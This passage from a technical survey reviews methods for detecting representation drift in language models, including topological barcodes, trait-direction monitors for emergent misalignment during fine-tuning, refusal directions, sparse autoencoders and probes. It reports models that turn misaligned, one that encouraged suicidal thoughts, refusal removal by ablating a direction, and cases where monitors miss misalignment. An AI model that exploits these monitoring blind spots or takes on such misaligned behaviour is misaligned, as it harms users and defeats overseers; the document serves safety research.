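Fay and colleagues also sorted the adversarial prompts by outcome and compared them on a simpler measure, how evenly nearby hidden states spread over different directions. In the middle layers, this spread was higher than for ordinary prompts both when the model obeyed the hidden instruction and when it ignored it. It was lower when the model refused. High spread therefore didn't distinguish successful attacks from ones the model ignored.

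### Batches, probes and cost

Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026) object in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* that barcode summaries require batches of inputs of the same kind. A system that receives one prompt at a time can't form such a batch without already knowing which prompts are adversarial. A mixed batch might still look unusual but wouldn't show which prompt was responsible.

Simple probes can classify a single hidden state. On Mistral 7B, one of Fay and colleagues' linear classifiers was right 99.5% of the time at layer 1 and 100% of the time at the other four layers tested. The barcode classifier was right 100% of the time at all five, but it used thousands of prompts for each decision. Even the weakest probe on unreduced hidden states, which was 87% accurate at layer 1, would almost never be wrong if it took a majority vote over 100 prompts of one kind and its errors were independent.

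The perfect scores are also weak evidence about performance on new prompts, because the training and test samples must have shared many hidden states. The dataset has just over 62,000 examples, but 64 samples of 4,096 require 262,144 draws for each kind of input.

Fay and colleagues accept that probes separate the inputs well, but argue that barcode summaries, unlike probes, describe how the shape of the cloud differs, in terms that apply to any model. This is a reasonable argument for using barcodes to describe drift, but not for using them to detect it. Even for description, the most informative number was usually the average death of the 0-bars, which is the average link length in the minimum spanning tree. This measures spread and requires no analysis of loops. They also found that statistics for loops correlated strongly with those for clusters.

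Some methods build the point cloud from a single input instead of a batch. Fayyazi and colleagues use the tokens of one response as points. They compute the barcode at each layer with and without a passage in the prompt, then measure the Wasserstein distance between the two barcodes. In tests on security logs, this identified the log entry behind a response with an average accuracy above 97% across four models. However, the method measures only how much a passage influences the response, and a helpful passage can have as much influence as a misleading one.

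Fay and colleagues also applied the method to single inputs, plotting each coordinate of the hidden state as a point given by its values in two successive layers. In Mistral 7B, ordinary prompts had more loop structure in early layers, and adversarial prompts had more from about layer 12 onward. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the coordinates. They report only averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, which do not show how well the method would classify a single prompt.

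Barcodes also take a lot of computation. Each sample of 4,096 hidden states took about 37 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. Five layers of one model took about 50 minutes on four such processors, which is acceptable for research but slow for monitoring.

### Ordinary unfamiliar inputs

Datta and colleagues tested image classifiers, not language models, on unfamiliar inputs that were not adversarial. A network trained to recognise digits received images from a broader set of handwritten characters, and another trained on ten categories of objects received images from a different set of categories. In the layer before the output, bars lasted longer on average for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. They attribute this to training, which pulls images of the same class into a tight cluster but doesn't enable the network to do the same for images unlike those it has learned. The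 longer-lasting loops that Fay and colleagues found may therefore partly be a response to unfamiliarity in general.

Kaleche compared barcodes with measures that take less computation, using sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of whole texts. Each window contained 200 texts. To simulate a change, Kaleche made the embeddings less varied, then adjusted them to restore the original mean and covariance exactly. The table shows how often each measure detected the change at a false-alarm rate of 1% on normal windows.

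| Measure | Changed windows detected | Time per window |
|---|---|---|
| First persistence landscape | 0% | 4.64 ms |
| Total persistence | 75% | 4.64 ms |
| Kurtosis | 100% | 0.04 ms |
| MMD with a well-chosen kernel width | 100% | 1.01 ms |

The first two rows use the same barcodes. The first persistence landscape keeps only the most prominent bar at each threshold, while total persistence adds the lengths of all the bars. A poor result with one summary is therefore weak evidence against barcodes in general. But kurtosis (here, the average fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance) detected every change with less than a hundredth of the computation.

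MMD's AUROC was only 0.60 with a kernel width equal to the median distance between embeddings, a common default, but 1.00 with a quarter of that width or less. Barcodes cover all scales at once, which helps if the size of the change is unknown, but Kaleche points out that trying several kernel widths also takes little compute. Barcodes can detect a change that kurtosis misses, as the ring and disc show, but they had no such advantage in these tests on real embeddings.

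### Following loops from layer to layer

An ordinary barcode describes one layer at a time. Zigzag persistence follows features across layers, so a bar runs from the layer where a loop appears to the layer where it disappears. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues used it in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2025) to study how four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters rearrange prompts in activation space.

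In each layer, the method links every prompt's last-token hidden state to its four nearest neighbours and fills in triangles as before. Between successive layers, it inserts a shape containing only the links and filled shapes common to both. If four prompts form a loop in layer 5 and the same links survive until a diagonal link splits the loop into two filled triangles in layer 10, the loop's bar runs from 5 to 10. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change which neighbours are nearest, so the growth of hidden states near the output doesn't by itself affect the result.

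Using sets of 500 prompts, Gardinazzi and colleagues found four phases:

- In the early layers, many loops appear and soon vanish, so the prompts change neighbours rapidly.
- In the middle layers, the loops that form tend to last, so neighbourhoods are more stable.
- Later layers make smaller adjustments.
- The last two or three layers rearrange the prompts again.

The phases were similar for film reviews, general text, mathematics and code, though the numbers differed. The phases describe how a model normally processes text. To measure drift with this method, researchers would have to compare the bars with those from reference inputs or a reference model.

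The phases were somewhat related to performance. Removing five successive layers did the most damage near the start of the network and little in the third phase. Gardinazzi and colleagues then used the bars to choose which layers to remove. In five tests, the resulting models were more accurate than those produced by two existing methods that removed the same number of layers. Accuracy was equal in three tests and lower in three. The losses could still be large, with Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU falling from 65% to 53% under either approach.

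### Barcodes during fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used barcodes to study drift during training. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on examples of helpful replies, harmless replies or both. At each checkpoint, they ran the same prompts, 250 of each kind, and computed barcodes for samples of 160 hidden states. They measured the speed of change as the Wasserstein distance between the 1-bars at successive checkpoints.

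Change was fastest within the first 5 to 20 training steps. In 11 of 12 runs, movement was more concentrated in the first third of training than if the checkpoints were in random order. During this early burst, the three kinds of training data produced indistinguishable changes. Later, the 0-bars became less equal in length in the three base models but more equal in Phi-3, which had already been instruction-tuned. The same kind of training can therefore move a topological measure in opposite directions, depending on the starting model.

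Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre and the change in its variance, detected the same burst but soon returned to baseline, while the Wasserstein distance stayed elevated for longer. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that barcodes reveal continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures don't detect. But some of the lingering distance might be noise. A cloud of random Gaussian points of the same size and dimension had about 238 loops, and tiny changes in many meaningless bars can add up to a noticeable distance.

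The Gaussian cloud also had a 0-bar entropy of about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. A sample of 160 points has 159 finite 0-bars, so its entropy can't exceed $\ln 159$, about 5.07. As with CKA on random noise, the points are all about equally far apart, so their 0-bars have nearly equal lengths and the entropy is close to its maximum. High entropy is therefore not evidence of meaningful structure.

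Malhotra and colleagues also compared when the barcodes and the models' next-token probabilities changed most. In four of nine runs, both changed most at the same checkpoint. In the other five, the barcodes did so one checkpoint (five training steps) earlier, which would give developers almost no warning.

The changes in shape also did not consistently track changes in refusal rates. The three base models refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful requests throughout training, even as their barcodes changed. In Phi-3, the refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data. These rates come from 60 prompts, so 2% to 3% is one or two refusals, and the test could easily have missed a small change in the base models' behaviour.

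## Movement along directions with a known meaning

A large drift by any of the measures so far could be an improvement, a deterioration or neither. Directional drift is movement along one chosen direction in activation space, such as one associated with harmlessness, so it indicates both how far the activations moved and whether they moved toward or away from harmlessness.

### Directions from contrasting prompts

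The usual way to find such a direction is to give a model two sets of prompts, one that brings out a trait and one that suppresses it. If the average hidden states under the two sets are $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$, the contrastive direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

$$d=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\|}.$$

Drift along this direction is the dot product $(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}})\cdot d$.

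Suppose that instructions to be safe produce an average hidden state of (5, 6), and instructions to ignore safety produce (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $d$ is (0.6, 0.8). A model whose average hidden state on ordinary prompts is (10, 10) could then drift in these ways:

| Average after training | Straight-line drift | Movement along $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| (13, 14) | 5 | +5 |
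| (7, 6) | 5 | −5 |
| (14, 7) | 5 | 0 |

The drift has the same magnitude in all three models, but the first has moved towards the states that safety instructions produce, the second has moved away from them, and the third has changed in an unrelated way.

A direction's label can be misleading if the prompts used to find the direction also differ in other ways. For example, if the safe prompts were also more formal, $d$ would partly measure formality. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reduces this problem by having a model process the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the response is identical, any difference between the two runs must come from the description. The resulting directions still overlapped somewhat with directions for writing style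 (0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The method also works for input-side drift. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters played 275 roles, such as a ghost or a bard. The axis is the average hidden state for the models' default behaviour minus the average for the roles. Hidden states stayed near the default end of the axis in conversations about coding, but drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily along the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its hidden states within the normal range along the axis mitigated this behaviour, which is evidence that the movement contributed to it.

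### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

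Emergent misalignment is a good test for directional drift because the training data look narrow while the damage is broad. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar directions in independently trained models, which is evidence that particular directions are involved. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, then removed them from the hidden states throughout training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented the broad damage by blocking much of the learning.

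Whether training misaligns a model can depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the resulting misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The added weights also turned abruptly during the first round of risky training but not in later rounds, so the turn was not a reliable sign of misalignment.

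### A monitor with seven directions

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether directional drift can reveal emergent misalignment during training. The experiments used versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

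For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each with 30 questions. They took the hidden state at the last token of each resulting prompt, which gave 150 states for the encouraging prompts and 150 for the discouraging ones. They chose a layer by adding the directions to the model's hidden states and checking that its answers changed as expected and stayed coherent.

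The monitoring then worked as follows:

1. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the hidden states. The prompts included "Explain how a neural network learns through backpropagation" and "I'm feeling really lonely lately."
2. They projected the change since the start of training onto the seven directions and divided by the length of the original average. The result was seven numbers per checkpoint.
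3. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used these numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

To measure the true share of misaligned answers, they asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned. If all 72 were gradable, that meant at least five misaligned answers, so a single answer could change a checkpoint's label.

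The researchers calibrated a separate random forest for each model, using training runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. They then tested the forests on runs with new datasets of risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The 36 test runs produced 468 checkpoints, 217 of which were dangerous.

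| Input to the monitor | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Drift magnitude | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| One "evil" direction | Ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
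| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

When both produced the same number of false alarms, the trait monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and drift magnitude missed 52. The monitor's use of seven numbers instead of one does not explain the difference, because seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

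Drift magnitude was still a fairly good signal, with an AUROC of 0.959, and much of its disadvantage came from the placement of the alarm threshold. The trait monitor's advantage also depended on the prediction method, since it had ten times as many false alarms with ridge regression.

The new datasets may also have been an easier test than they seem, because the two that caused misalignment consisted of harmful advice and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues excluded the medical data from calibration and tested on them, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

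The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8%, so the result also doesn't show that the monitor needs a profile of seven distinct traits. The directions overlap considerably, and the ranking of the traits by importance differed between models. Nghiem and colleagues therefore treat the seven as a joint coordinate system rather than as separate measurements of honesty, power-seeking and so on.

### Benign training with large drift

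A matched test provides better evidence that the monitor responds to more than general drift. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports. Misalignment rates were 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, after training on the reckless answers and 0% to 0.5% after training on the safe ones.

Training on the safe answers still moved the models a long way. Benign drift was 72% as large as dangerous drift in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. The monitor's predictions differed more sharply. It predicted only 21% as much misalignment under benign training as under dangerous training in Llama, and 39% as much in Qwen. Across all checkpoints in this test, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. Four of its six misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

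Within each model, dangerous training caused more drift than benign training. But benign training caused more drift in Llama than dangerous training did in any of the other three models, even after scaling by the length of the original hidden state. A drift threshold that worked for Mistral would therefore flag a harmless version of Llama as dangerous.

The control is imperfect because GPT-4o wrote the safe answers, which may differ from the reckless ones in length or style as well as in safety. Rao and colleagues' findings make this a reasonable concern.

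Benign drift can also build up over a long training run. In 626-step runs on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on movement along the main axis of drift wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps as an input and calibrating the alarm on long benign runs reduced this to at most 2.8% in any model. The revised alarm still flagged every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice.

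### No early warning, but a cheap check

The alarm came before the run crossed the misalignment threshold in four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead time was zero. The monitor therefore detects misalignment that a behavioural test could already find, but with less computation, because it doesn't need the model to write answers or another model to grade them.

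A warning that comes only when the failure begins can still be useful if developers keep earlier checkpoints. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code had, on average, completed 93% of their task learning before broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping training earlier would have avoided it completely and kept at least 90% of task performance.

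### Where the monitor failed

Nghiem and colleagues also changed the conditions between calibration and use:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Reworded prompts for finding the directions | 8.8% |
| Training all weights instead of a LoRA adapter | 21.7% |
| New model, Phi-4 14B | 0% |
| New model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% |
| Models misaligned before training began | 100% |
| No harmful-advice data in calibration | 7.6% |
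| No harmful-advice or extreme-sports data in calibration | 68.0% |

For the new models, the monitor was calibrated on the four smaller ones. On Phi-4, its only errors were false alarms on 7.4% of safe checkpoints. On Qwen 14B, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, while ridge regression, the weakest method in the main test, missed 34.5%. Recalibrating the random forest on Qwen 14B's own training runs reduced its misses to 16.4%. Without that recalibration, the random forest was the worst method on Qwen 14B despite being the best on familiar models, and nothing in the original results would have predicted this.

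The failure on misaligned starting models is more basic. Drift measures change from a reference point, and a model that starts out misaligned may stay misaligned without moving much. Recalibration did not solve the problem, because at thresholds from 5% to 15% the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous.

Removing calibration data can stop a monitor from working because a random forest predicts averages of outcomes in its calibration data, so it can never predict a higher misalignment rate than the highest it was given. Without the advice and extreme-sports data, Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoints with a misalignment rate above 6%, so their monitors could not have raised an alarm whatever the hidden states were. Mistral still had 65 such checkpoints, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. Anyone using this method therefore has to produce some misaligned models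 first.

### When the direction itself moves

The trait monitor keeps its directions fixed, but training can change which direction corresponds to a behaviour. The best-studied example is refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) summarises earlier work by Arditi and colleagues on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests gave a direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction from the hidden states almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

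*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recalculated the refusal direction during instruction tuning and found that it rotated in all three models tested, fastest early in training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the layer and token position where researchers find the direction can also shift.

A smaller projection onto the old direction can mean that the direction has rotated or that the two groups it separates have moved closer together. Suppose the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests are 10 units apart, and training rotates the difference between them by 60 degrees. The projection of that difference onto the old direction falls to 5, although the groups are as far apart as before. It would also fall to 5 if the direction stayed fixed and the groups moved to 5 units apart. *RefusalGuard*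 (2026) therefore measures separately whether harmful requests have moved away from the region linked to refusal and whether that region has changed.

Keeping a model's refusal direction close to the original doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a succession of ordinary tasks and tested two ways of keeping them safe. One mixed in examples of good refusals and of helpful answers to harmless requests. The other trained the model to match the original model's output scores on the same examples. In Mistral, matching the scores kept the refusal direction closer to the original, but it lowered the success rate of harmful requests by only 5.4 percentage points relative to the original model. Mixing in the examples lowered it by 51.1 points, but also raised refusals of harmless requests by 53.4 points, so the model had become more cautious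 in general, not just better at recognising harm. In Llama, most refusals survived when the researchers removed the model's current refusal direction, which suggests that the model no longer relied on that direction alone.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Contrastive directions only cover traits that researchers have thought to test. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's hidden states. It is a small network that converts a hidden state $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then uses them to reconstruct $x$:

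$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

In this version, TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature. Because so few features are active at once, many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Researchers identify the concept afterwards from the texts that activate the feature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)*, for example, describes a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Of all the features tested, it steered the original model towards misalignment most effectively.

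In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, then applied the same autoencoders to the chat versions of those models. Reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse on the chat models with chat data than on the base models with general text. The change of text accounted for about 5 percentage points of this and the change of model for only 2 to 3, so most of the decline was due to input-side drift.

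To check whether this was only because the hidden states had barely changed, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens for which the cosine similarity between base and chat hidden states was below 0.9, roughly 13% to 17% of tokens. For these tokens, the chat hidden state was closer to its autoencoder reconstruction than to the base hidden state, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error. The active features had also changed. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features and they share 50, this ratio is 50/150, or 0.33.

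Refusal provides a more direct test. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features that were most active in the chat model on harmful requests relative to harmless ones, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this approximate direction from the chat model's hidden states cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the true direction. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. When they instead selected 64 features using the base model's activations, removing the combined direction left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time. The two sets shared only five features.

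This is good evidence that refusal draws on features that existed before chat training, but weaker evidence that nothing new appeared. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounted for about a quarter of that direction's squared length ($0.51^2\approx0.26$). The rest could include existing features outside the selected 64, or something missing from the base model's dictionary. Galichin and colleagues also cite studies that found features specific to the fine-tuned model by training autoencoders on both models together or on the differences between them.

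### Similar hidden states, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found an even larger gap between hidden-state similarity and feature similarity. After a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model was fine-tuned on a logical reasoning task, its hidden states at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with those of the original model, but its feature activations had a similarity of only 0.557. The study concludes that the hidden states appeared stable even though their meaning had changed substantially.

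Part of the gap may come from a large component common to all the hidden states, which can keep cosine similarity high even when other components change. For example, a hidden state that changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original. If the autoencoder subtracts the common component and has one feature for each of the other coordinates, the feature activations change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. Centring the hidden states would reveal the same change without an autoencoder. The autoencoder in this study can also magnify small changes, because it sets a feature to zero whenever the feature falls below a threshold.

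The study did not test whether larger changes in features went with worse answers, so a similarity of 0.557 isn't in itself a sign of damage. Its claim that safety training is unusual in acting mainly on early layers is doubtful. The claim rests on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7, compared with 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten features for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts mean only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By cosine similarity, safety training changed the features more at layer 22 (0.707) than at layer 7 (0.898), as the other tasks did.

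Both studies find that fine-tuning can change which features are active even when the hidden states look similar. Neither can show how much of the change comes from new features, because both describe the fine-tuned model with a dictionary learned from the model before fine-tuning. Such a dictionary can only represent a change as a different mixture of old features, plus an error.

### Activity in unused directions

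Pandey (2025), in *Zero-Direction Probing*, proposes looking instead at directions that the original model doesn't use. If $H$ is the original activation matrix, its null space contains every direction $v$ for which $Hv=0$, meaning that no reference input has any component along it. Let the columns of $V_0$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this space. The proposed measure is the share of the new activation matrix $\hat H$ that lies in it:

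$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\|\hat H V_0\|_F^2}{\|\hat H\|_F^2}.$$

For example, suppose three inputs originally have hidden states (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), so the second coordinate is unused. After training, the states are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). The squared entries in the second coordinate add up to 2 and all the squared entries add up to 16, so the leakage is 12.5%. The measure needs no labels or chosen traits, but it does not detect changes within the directions already in use. If training changed the states to (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and (−3, 0), the leakage would be zero.

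The proposal is theoretical, and Pandey leaves experiments to later work. One of its results is also wrong. Pandey claims that any leakage implies a change of at least a certain strength in every direction, but the inequality in the proof only implies a change of that strength in at least one direction. For example, in a model with two unused directions, training could activate one and leave the other inactive.

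The number of unused directions also depends on the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 2,304 coordinates, at least 1,304 directions are unused because there are too few prompts. New prompts would produce activity in some of these directions even if the weights stayed the same, so the measure would have to use the same prompts before and after training. Using many more prompts might leave no direction completely unused, and researchers would then have to choose a threshold below which a direction counts as unused.

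Pandey's alarm threshold would also be hard to reach. Pandey sets it by assuming that the new hidden states are random noise spread evenly over all coordinates. Under that assumption, 1,304 of 2,304 directions would contain about 57% of the total squared activity, so the alarm would not trigger until more than half of the model's activity had moved into directions it previously did not use.

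## Lost information and readouts that no longer fit

When a probe stops working after a shift, the hidden states may have lost the information, or they may still contain it in a form the probe can't read. Researchers can separate these cases by training a new probe on hidden states from after the shift and comparing it with the old one. If only the old probe fails, the hidden states still contain the information in a different form. If the new probe fails too, that kind of probe can no longer recover the information.

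### Classes that rotate and classes that merge

Suppose the hidden states for true statements cluster around (1, 0) and those for false statements around (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.92. More generally, if two normally distributed classes have equal spread and their centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart along the probe's axis, then

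$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi(d/\sqrt2),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Rotating the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ reduces $d$ from 2 to $2\cos\theta$ for the fixed probe, but a retrained probe can follow the new axis. Moving the centres closer together reduces $d$ for both.

| Change | Fixed probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
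| Rotation by 60 degrees | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 180 degrees | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Centres move to 1 apart | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Centres coincide | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The fixed probe scores 0.76 both after a 60-degree rotation and after a partial merger, so we cannot tell from its score alone which change occurred. A projection onto an old refusal direction is ambiguous in the same way.

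A retrained probe can miss information that is still there. If true statements cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones around (1, −1) and (−1, 1), a linear probe can't separate them, though a small neural network could. The probe may also have too few training examples, or the information may have moved to another layer or token.

### Fixed and retrained probes in language models

Representations can move and lose information at the same time. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe fixed on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one retrained at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The study warns against attributing 0.072 of the fixed probe's decline to lost information and the other 0.078 to rotation, because the two effects don't add up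 that way. In the example above, halving the distance between the centres lowers the score by 0.16, and so does rotating by 60 degrees, but doing both lowers it by 0.28.

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) provides a clearer case of loss. It examined a model converted from an ordinary "teacher" model so that its weights can take only three values. A newly trained linear probe on the final layer chose the right answer to 43.76% of MMLU questions for the teacher but only 26.19% for the ternary model. Guessing gives 25%, so this is good evidence that the ternary model's final layer no longer holds the answers in linear form. Earlier layers might still hold some of them.

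Fixed probes can also still work after a model has changed considerably. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one tuned on instructions and one on reasoning written by a stronger model. The probes still worked even though the hidden states had rotated. A modest rotation of 20 degrees would lower the AUROC in the example only from 0.92 to 0.91. How well a fixed probe keeps working also depends on its design. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one type of fixed probe for predicting correct answers kept an AUROC of about 0.75 until the end of pretraining, while another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

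A fixed probe can fail when the input changes, even if the model's weights stay the same. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that removing sentence numbers from a text cut the accuracy of its fixed probes from 21–29% to 11–12%. The paper cautions that such a failure doesn't show that the information is unrecoverable.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, then replayed conversations in which a model claimed to be conscious or to be a god. The probe kept working on general questions about science, but on questions related to the conversation it scored the non-factual answers as more factual. This reversal happened even though the probe's training data included prompts that told the model to answer everything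 with the opposite of the truth. A developer who checked the probe only on general questions would miss it.

### Different hidden states, same function

A fixed probe can fail even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed at all. The reason is the compensation already described for CCA, in which the next layer reverses an invertible change. Braun and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network with hidden state $h=W_1x$ and output $\hat y=W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

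$$\hat y=W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x.$$

The hidden state becomes $Qh$. For example, suppose $h$ is (3, 1) and the second layer has weights (1, 1), so it adds the two coordinates and outputs 4. If $Q$ is a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation, the hidden state becomes (−1, 3) and the second layer's weights become (−1, 1), so the layer still outputs 4. An outside probe that still added the coordinates would output 2.

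In a simulation, Braun and colleagues changed a network's weights at random among settings that solve the task equally well. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's error never rose. The hidden states could vary so much that the team was able to arrange them in the shape of an elephant.

That freedom shrinks if the network must also tolerate random noise in its weights. The solutions that tolerate it best can differ only by rotations and reflections of their hidden states, so the training data determine the dot product between the hidden states of any two inputs. CKA between two such solutions would be 1, but cosine shift could be large and a fixed decoder could fail. However, the analysis doesn't show which solutions training reaches.

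Most networks apply a nonlinear function between their matrices, which limits the changes a later matrix can undo. A common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so it would turn the rotated state (−1, 3) into (0, 3), and no later matrix could restore the lost coordinate. If the coordinates of a ReLU network are instead reordered or multiplied by positive numbers, the next matrix can still undo the change and keep the output the same.

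Transformers keep some of the freedom inside their attention blocks. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that any invertible change to the value vectors, which carry information between positions, has no effect if the next matrix applies the inverse. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a similar freedom for queries and keys, the vectors that set how much attention each position receives. But many models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that this leaves only the freedom to rotate coordinate pairs separately. It also notes that a feedforward block's weights can't fully absorb a rotation of its inner vectors.

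In transformers with RMSNorm, which rescales each vector by its overall size, the hidden states that pass from layer to layer can also rotate without changing the output. *ARO* (2026) shows that this works if every matrix that reads or writes the hidden states rotates with them. A general stretch would change the output, because it would alter the sizes that RMSNorm uses. There is no obvious reason for ordinary fine-tuning to produce such a coordinated rotation, so a large rotation in a fine-tuned transformer is harder to dismiss as harmless than one in a linear network.

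If two language models always give the same next-token probabilities, and those probabilities are varied enough, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map, according to *All or None* (2024). A retrained linear probe should then work equally well on both. This guarantee doesn't hold when the probabilities are only nearly identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs such models with highly dissimilar representations.

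### Does information about truth survive unfamiliar wording?

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used retrained probes to study input-side drift. They tested ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets: True-False (simple statements about topics such as cities and animals), MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. They altered the statements in several ways:

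- one to five random typos
- stray punctuation, from every 25 characters to every five
- negation
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

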